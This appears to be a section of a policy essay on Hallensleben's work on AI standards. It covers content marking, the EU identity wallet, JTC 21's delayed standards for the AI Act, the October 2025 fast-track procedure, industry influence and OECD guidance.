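Content marking has advanced further than the proposal for pseudonyms. In his 2025 article, Hallensleben listed watermarks and provenance records among possible subjects for future standards, and mentioned the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry project, as a starting point. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, while a provenance record is signed data attached to a file that shows how the file was made and edited. The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable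 form. To help them comply, the Commission began work in late 2025 on a voluntary code of practice, whose first draft combined several marking techniques because none was reliable enough alone.

Marking works best with companies that follow the rules. A propagandist can use a model that adds no watermark, or strip the record from a file, so a missing mark doesn't show that content was made without AI. A mark also describes only the content, not whether a person is behind the account that posted it.

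The EU digital identity wallet comes closer to what the group wanted. A 2024 regulation obliges every member state to offer one by the end of 2026 and lets people use pseudonyms unless the law requires them to identify themselves. The Commission had proposed the wallet in June 2021, before the StandICT report, and there is no evidence that the group influenced the rules on pseudonyms. Public acceptance, which the group had named as a weak point of ID cards, also remains uncertain for the wallet. A Euronews article in September 2026 was headlined *Vertrauen Sie einer einzigen App Ihre gesamte digitale Identität an?* ("Do you entrust your entire digital identity to a single app?").

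The wallet also lacks a crucial part of the proposal, since it does not by itself stop Anna from reviewing the lawnmower twice. Its pseudonyms can protect her name, but they use WebAuthn, a web standard for logging in without a password, which normally allows one person to register several accounts on the same site.

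## Standards for the EU AI Act and guidance at the OECD, 2021 to 2026

CEN and CENELEC set up Hallensleben's committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Like the AI label and pseudonymous identities, its standards are voluntary, but following them will be the safest way to comply with the EU AI Act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (how a provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements). The Commission wanted them by April 2025, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament.

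By late 2024 JTC 21 had more than 140 experts in five working groups, with over 40 work items. Another 1,000 to 2,000 people contributed through about 24 national committees. Hallensleben called it the biggest standardisation effort in Europe to date.

As chair, Hallensleben can steer this effort but cannot decide the content, and the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC can change the procedure without the committee's agreement. He can also be more open about the work than the rules require. In autumn 2024 he published an overview of several dozen work items, which he called "highly unusual" for a standards committee.

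### His case for standards, and how it has held up

In his article on generative AI and standards, Hallensleben based his case on expertise, speed and near-unanimous agreement. In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, his slides for a summit in Copenhagen, Hallensleben (2025) went further and called consensus a second, "invisible" product of standards work, alongside the documents. In JTC 21, consensus means agreement between large and small companies, European and foreign ones, firms that build AI and firms that use it, and industry and civil society.

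The argument that standards can be developed faster than legislation has not held for the AI Act. The EU took about three years to go from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to the published law in July 2024. JTC 21 took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request to finish its first standard under the Act, and most of the others are still unfinished.

Expertise has also been scarcer than his argument suggests. Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that a shortage of technical expertise largely explained the delays, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes for a JTC 21 task group. Lawmakers would hardly have done better on their own, but a standards committee cannot just write down what specialists already know on a subject such as bias, where researchers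 have not settled on methods.

Some of the open questions are also political. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks to an "acceptable" level, but the Act does not say what that level is. *Standardised bias*, an article on the European standards bodies, describes the resulting dilemma. A committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer such questions itself, but if it waits for groups with opposing interests to agree, it may wait forever. With the AI label, Hallensleben had avoided this problem by describing products and leaving minimum grades to politicians. JTC 21 cannot do the same, because the politicians have left the question to it.

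A committee can still avoid the question by prescribing steps instead of results. It can require a company to test its hiring software for bias and document what it did about any it found, without saying how much bias is too much. The company could then follow the standard and still sell software that rejects qualified women more often than men. In *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, Hallensleben acknowledged that this approach "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". The group itself warned more bluntly that products with a CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU rules) may still discriminate. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), an article on the news site Euronews, presented the group's warning as Hallensleben's view.

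### Missed deadlines

Hallensleben announced the first delay on 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force, when he told the news service MLex that the standards would probably take about eight months longer than planned. Brandstätter (2024) reported in *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says* that the aim was now to balance quality against timely delivery. In April 2025 CEN-CENELEC extended the estimate into 2026, according to Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, written after November 2025, gave April 2027 as the expected date for several of the standards.

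| Date of estimate | Origin | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission's request | April 2025 |
| August 2024 | Hallensleben | End of 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN-CENELEC | 2026 |
| October 2025 | Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| After November 2025 | Report by CADE | April 2027 for several standards |

The Commission also revised its request in June 2025. The new deadline was August 2025 according to Marcelin and August 2026 according to a presentation to the Council of the EU, and JTC 21 missed both.

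The original deadline was never realistic, because it left nine months after publication of the final law and a standard typically takes three to four years. Hallensleben's Copenhagen slides list further causes of the delay: people read the Act differently, some tried to renegotiate it through the standards, and some put their own interests above the need for a timely compromise.

Another difficulty was reusing international standards. Hallensleben wrote that JTC 21 wanted to reuse as many as possible, to save time and avoid divergence. The obvious candidate for quality management was ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission rejected it as a basis for complying with the Act because its concept of risk and overall objective were too different from the Act's, so JTC 21 wrote its own standard.

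### The emergency measures of October 2025

Normally, once a working group agrees on a draft, the draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national standards body. The experts then deal with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.

Between 14 and 16 October 2025, the Technical Boards changed this procedure for JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the new steps:

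1. A small group of experts already active in the committee finishes six of the most delayed drafts.
2. The working groups receive each draft for information and final comments.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry as usual.
4. If the result is positive, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and publish the standard. They deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version.

The last step matters most. If a consumer group finds a serious gap during the enquiry in the draft on bias, and the national bodies approve the draft anyway, companies could start using a standard with that gap.

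The fast-tracked drafts concern trustworthiness, data sets and bias, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS. The experts also found these subjects the hardest to agree on. Leaders of several of the standards projects protested in a letter, which MLex reported on 23 October in *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They objected to having handpicked experts finish the drafts, arguing that this broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. The Commission supported the measures.

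Hallensleben has made no known public comment on the decision. The closest is his Copenhagen slides, which list "procedural exceptions" and extra secretarial help among the remedies for time pressure, with the aim of "more time for consensus building". The title slide is dated 15 September 2025, a month before the decision. But he probably updated the slides after the Boards met, because they describe the enquiry on the quality management standard as under way, and it began only after that meeting. He seems to have accepted the measures, at least in public.

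This is hard to reconcile with his own argument that standards get their legitimacy from near-unanimity. A small drafting group is a minor problem, since someone has to write the text and the others can still object. Publishing a standard before addressing the public's comments is more serious, especially when the standard concerns people's rights.

### The standards and the Act in late 2026

In October 2026 CEN and CENELEC published the standard on quality management systems, which sets out how providers should organise their work so that their AI systems meet the Act's requirements. As of 21 October, the other requested standards were still in development. The quality management draft was almost ready for enquiry when the Technical Boards met, so it was probably not one of the six they fast-tracked. The Commission does not appear to have cited the standard in the Official Journal, and without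 a citation it gives no presumption of conformity.

The other standards were far from finished at the end of 2025. The experts working on risk management were reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text. The Commission had found so many weaknesses in the cybersecurity draft that the experts responsible were rewriting it. There was still no working draft on data sets or bias, and the newsletter carried an appeal for more contributions on data sets.

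The EU has meanwhile postponed the rules that the standards support. On 29 May 2026 the Council and the Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and cites the missing standards as one reason for doing so.

| Systems | Original start of the high-risk rules | New start |
|---|---|---|
| AI in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and education | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
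| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Hallensleben had argued against a long delay in *Don't abandon our values*, an article he wrote with Kai Zenner, who heads the office of MEP Axel Voss. The article probably dates from spring or early summer 2025, because it treats the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models as unfinished, and the Commission published the final code that July. At the time, the Commission was reportedly considering a pause, and the US government had reportedly asked for one.

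Zenner and Hallensleben accepted that the Act needed simplification and some adjustment. They wrote that "a few more months" to prepare for the high-risk rules might even be imperative. But they rejected a long suspension because they thought it would prolong legal uncertainty for European companies and suggest that the EU gives in to pressure. They preferred that the EU bundle support for small companies, consider a central enforcement agency and invest in European digital infrastructure, including "AI quality with measurable indicators", which is close to Resaro's business.

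The EU chose a longer delay than Zenner and Hallensleben wanted, giving companies that sell hiring software 16 more months and makers of medical devices 12. The law sets new dates, so this is not the indefinite suspension they had warned against. The committee that Hallensleben chairs also contributed substantially to the delay. He and Zenner mentioned that the standards "still need a lot of work", but none of their three proposals would have finished the standards sooner.

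### Secrecy and the weight of industry

Corporate Europe Observatory argued in January 2025 that technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot see how. CEN-CENELEC publishes no list of participants, so the group searched online for people who claimed to be involved and found 143. Of these, 78 (55%) worked for companies or consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four representatives. A company with branches in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

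Hallensleben agreed with part of the criticism. He told the group that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit organisations, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". He also said that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

The Commission first answered that it was "not responsible" for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produce them (European Commission (2025)). It acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants, but considered this natural for highly technical work. After Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, the Commission gave a fuller answer in February 2026. It accepted a duty to monitor the work in detail and noted that seven of its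 officials followed JTC 21 as observers. It also cited a survey of the committee, begun in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

Neither count is reliable. The group's search could find only people who mention their committee work online, which consultants and company employees have good reason to do. The survey's results depended on who answered, and some of the "independents" could be consultants with industry clients. A list of the experts' employers would settle the question, but even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

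Numbers also do not fully measure influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade unions lead the one on inclusiveness. The EU pays such organisations to take part in standards work. The consumer association ANEC, for example, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, including those on AI.

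Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the affiliations of experts, the clients of consultants and the minutes of meetings made public, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. CEN-CENELEC answered that its working documents are confidential, but that anyone can comment during the enquiry and JTC 21 already publishes more than other committees, through a website and a newsletter. The Commission rejected the expert-group rules because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI. That is a good reason to allow such conflicts, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret, since an expert from Microsoft can contribute just as well when the public knows where she works.

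The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration by the Commission, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so. The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so she made no finding about JTC 21 or its chair.

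### Generative AI

The Commission's 2023 request did not mention generative AI, and in late 2024 JTC 21 had no work item on it. Hallensleben explained that standardisation usually begins once a technology is fairly stable, and generative AI was not. The leading AI companies were also too busy competing to spare their engineers for committee work.

He added that the capabilities of large models "might have started to level off", but they have kept improving since. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines, none of the models tested for its release in January 2025 reached 10%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. This progress strengthens his main point, because a standard for testing such models can become outdated while a committee is still writing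 it.

In May 2025 Hallensleben expected the Commission to begin work on a request for standards on general-purpose models later that year. The Commission had issued no such request by October 2026, and refers companies to its code of practice instead.

### Guidance at the OECD

Hallensleben's work at the OECD concerns similar questions but is not tied to a law. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) describes a system by its effects on people and the planet, its economic context, its data, its model and its task. Like the VDE label, it gives people with different views a common way to describe a system, but it does not grade systems. It is unclear how much of the framework is Hallensleben's own work.

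Hallensleben went on to co-chair the OECD's group on AI risk and accountability. The group set out to extend to AI the OECD's due diligence guidance, which explains how companies should find and address harm connected with their business. He compared the plan to the EU system because the guidance would set high-level requirements and point to existing standards for the details. His slides from May 2025 list several candidates, including the AI risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST and ISO 31000, a general standard on managing risk.

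The comparison holds for the division of labour but not for the legal effect. A company that follows one of these standards gains no presumption of conformity, because the OECD has no product law for it to conform to. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies have a complaints procedure, and national contact points can mediate but cannot impose fines. Hallensleben expected governments to agree on the new guidance and the OECD to publish it in 2025, but it is unclear whether they met that date.
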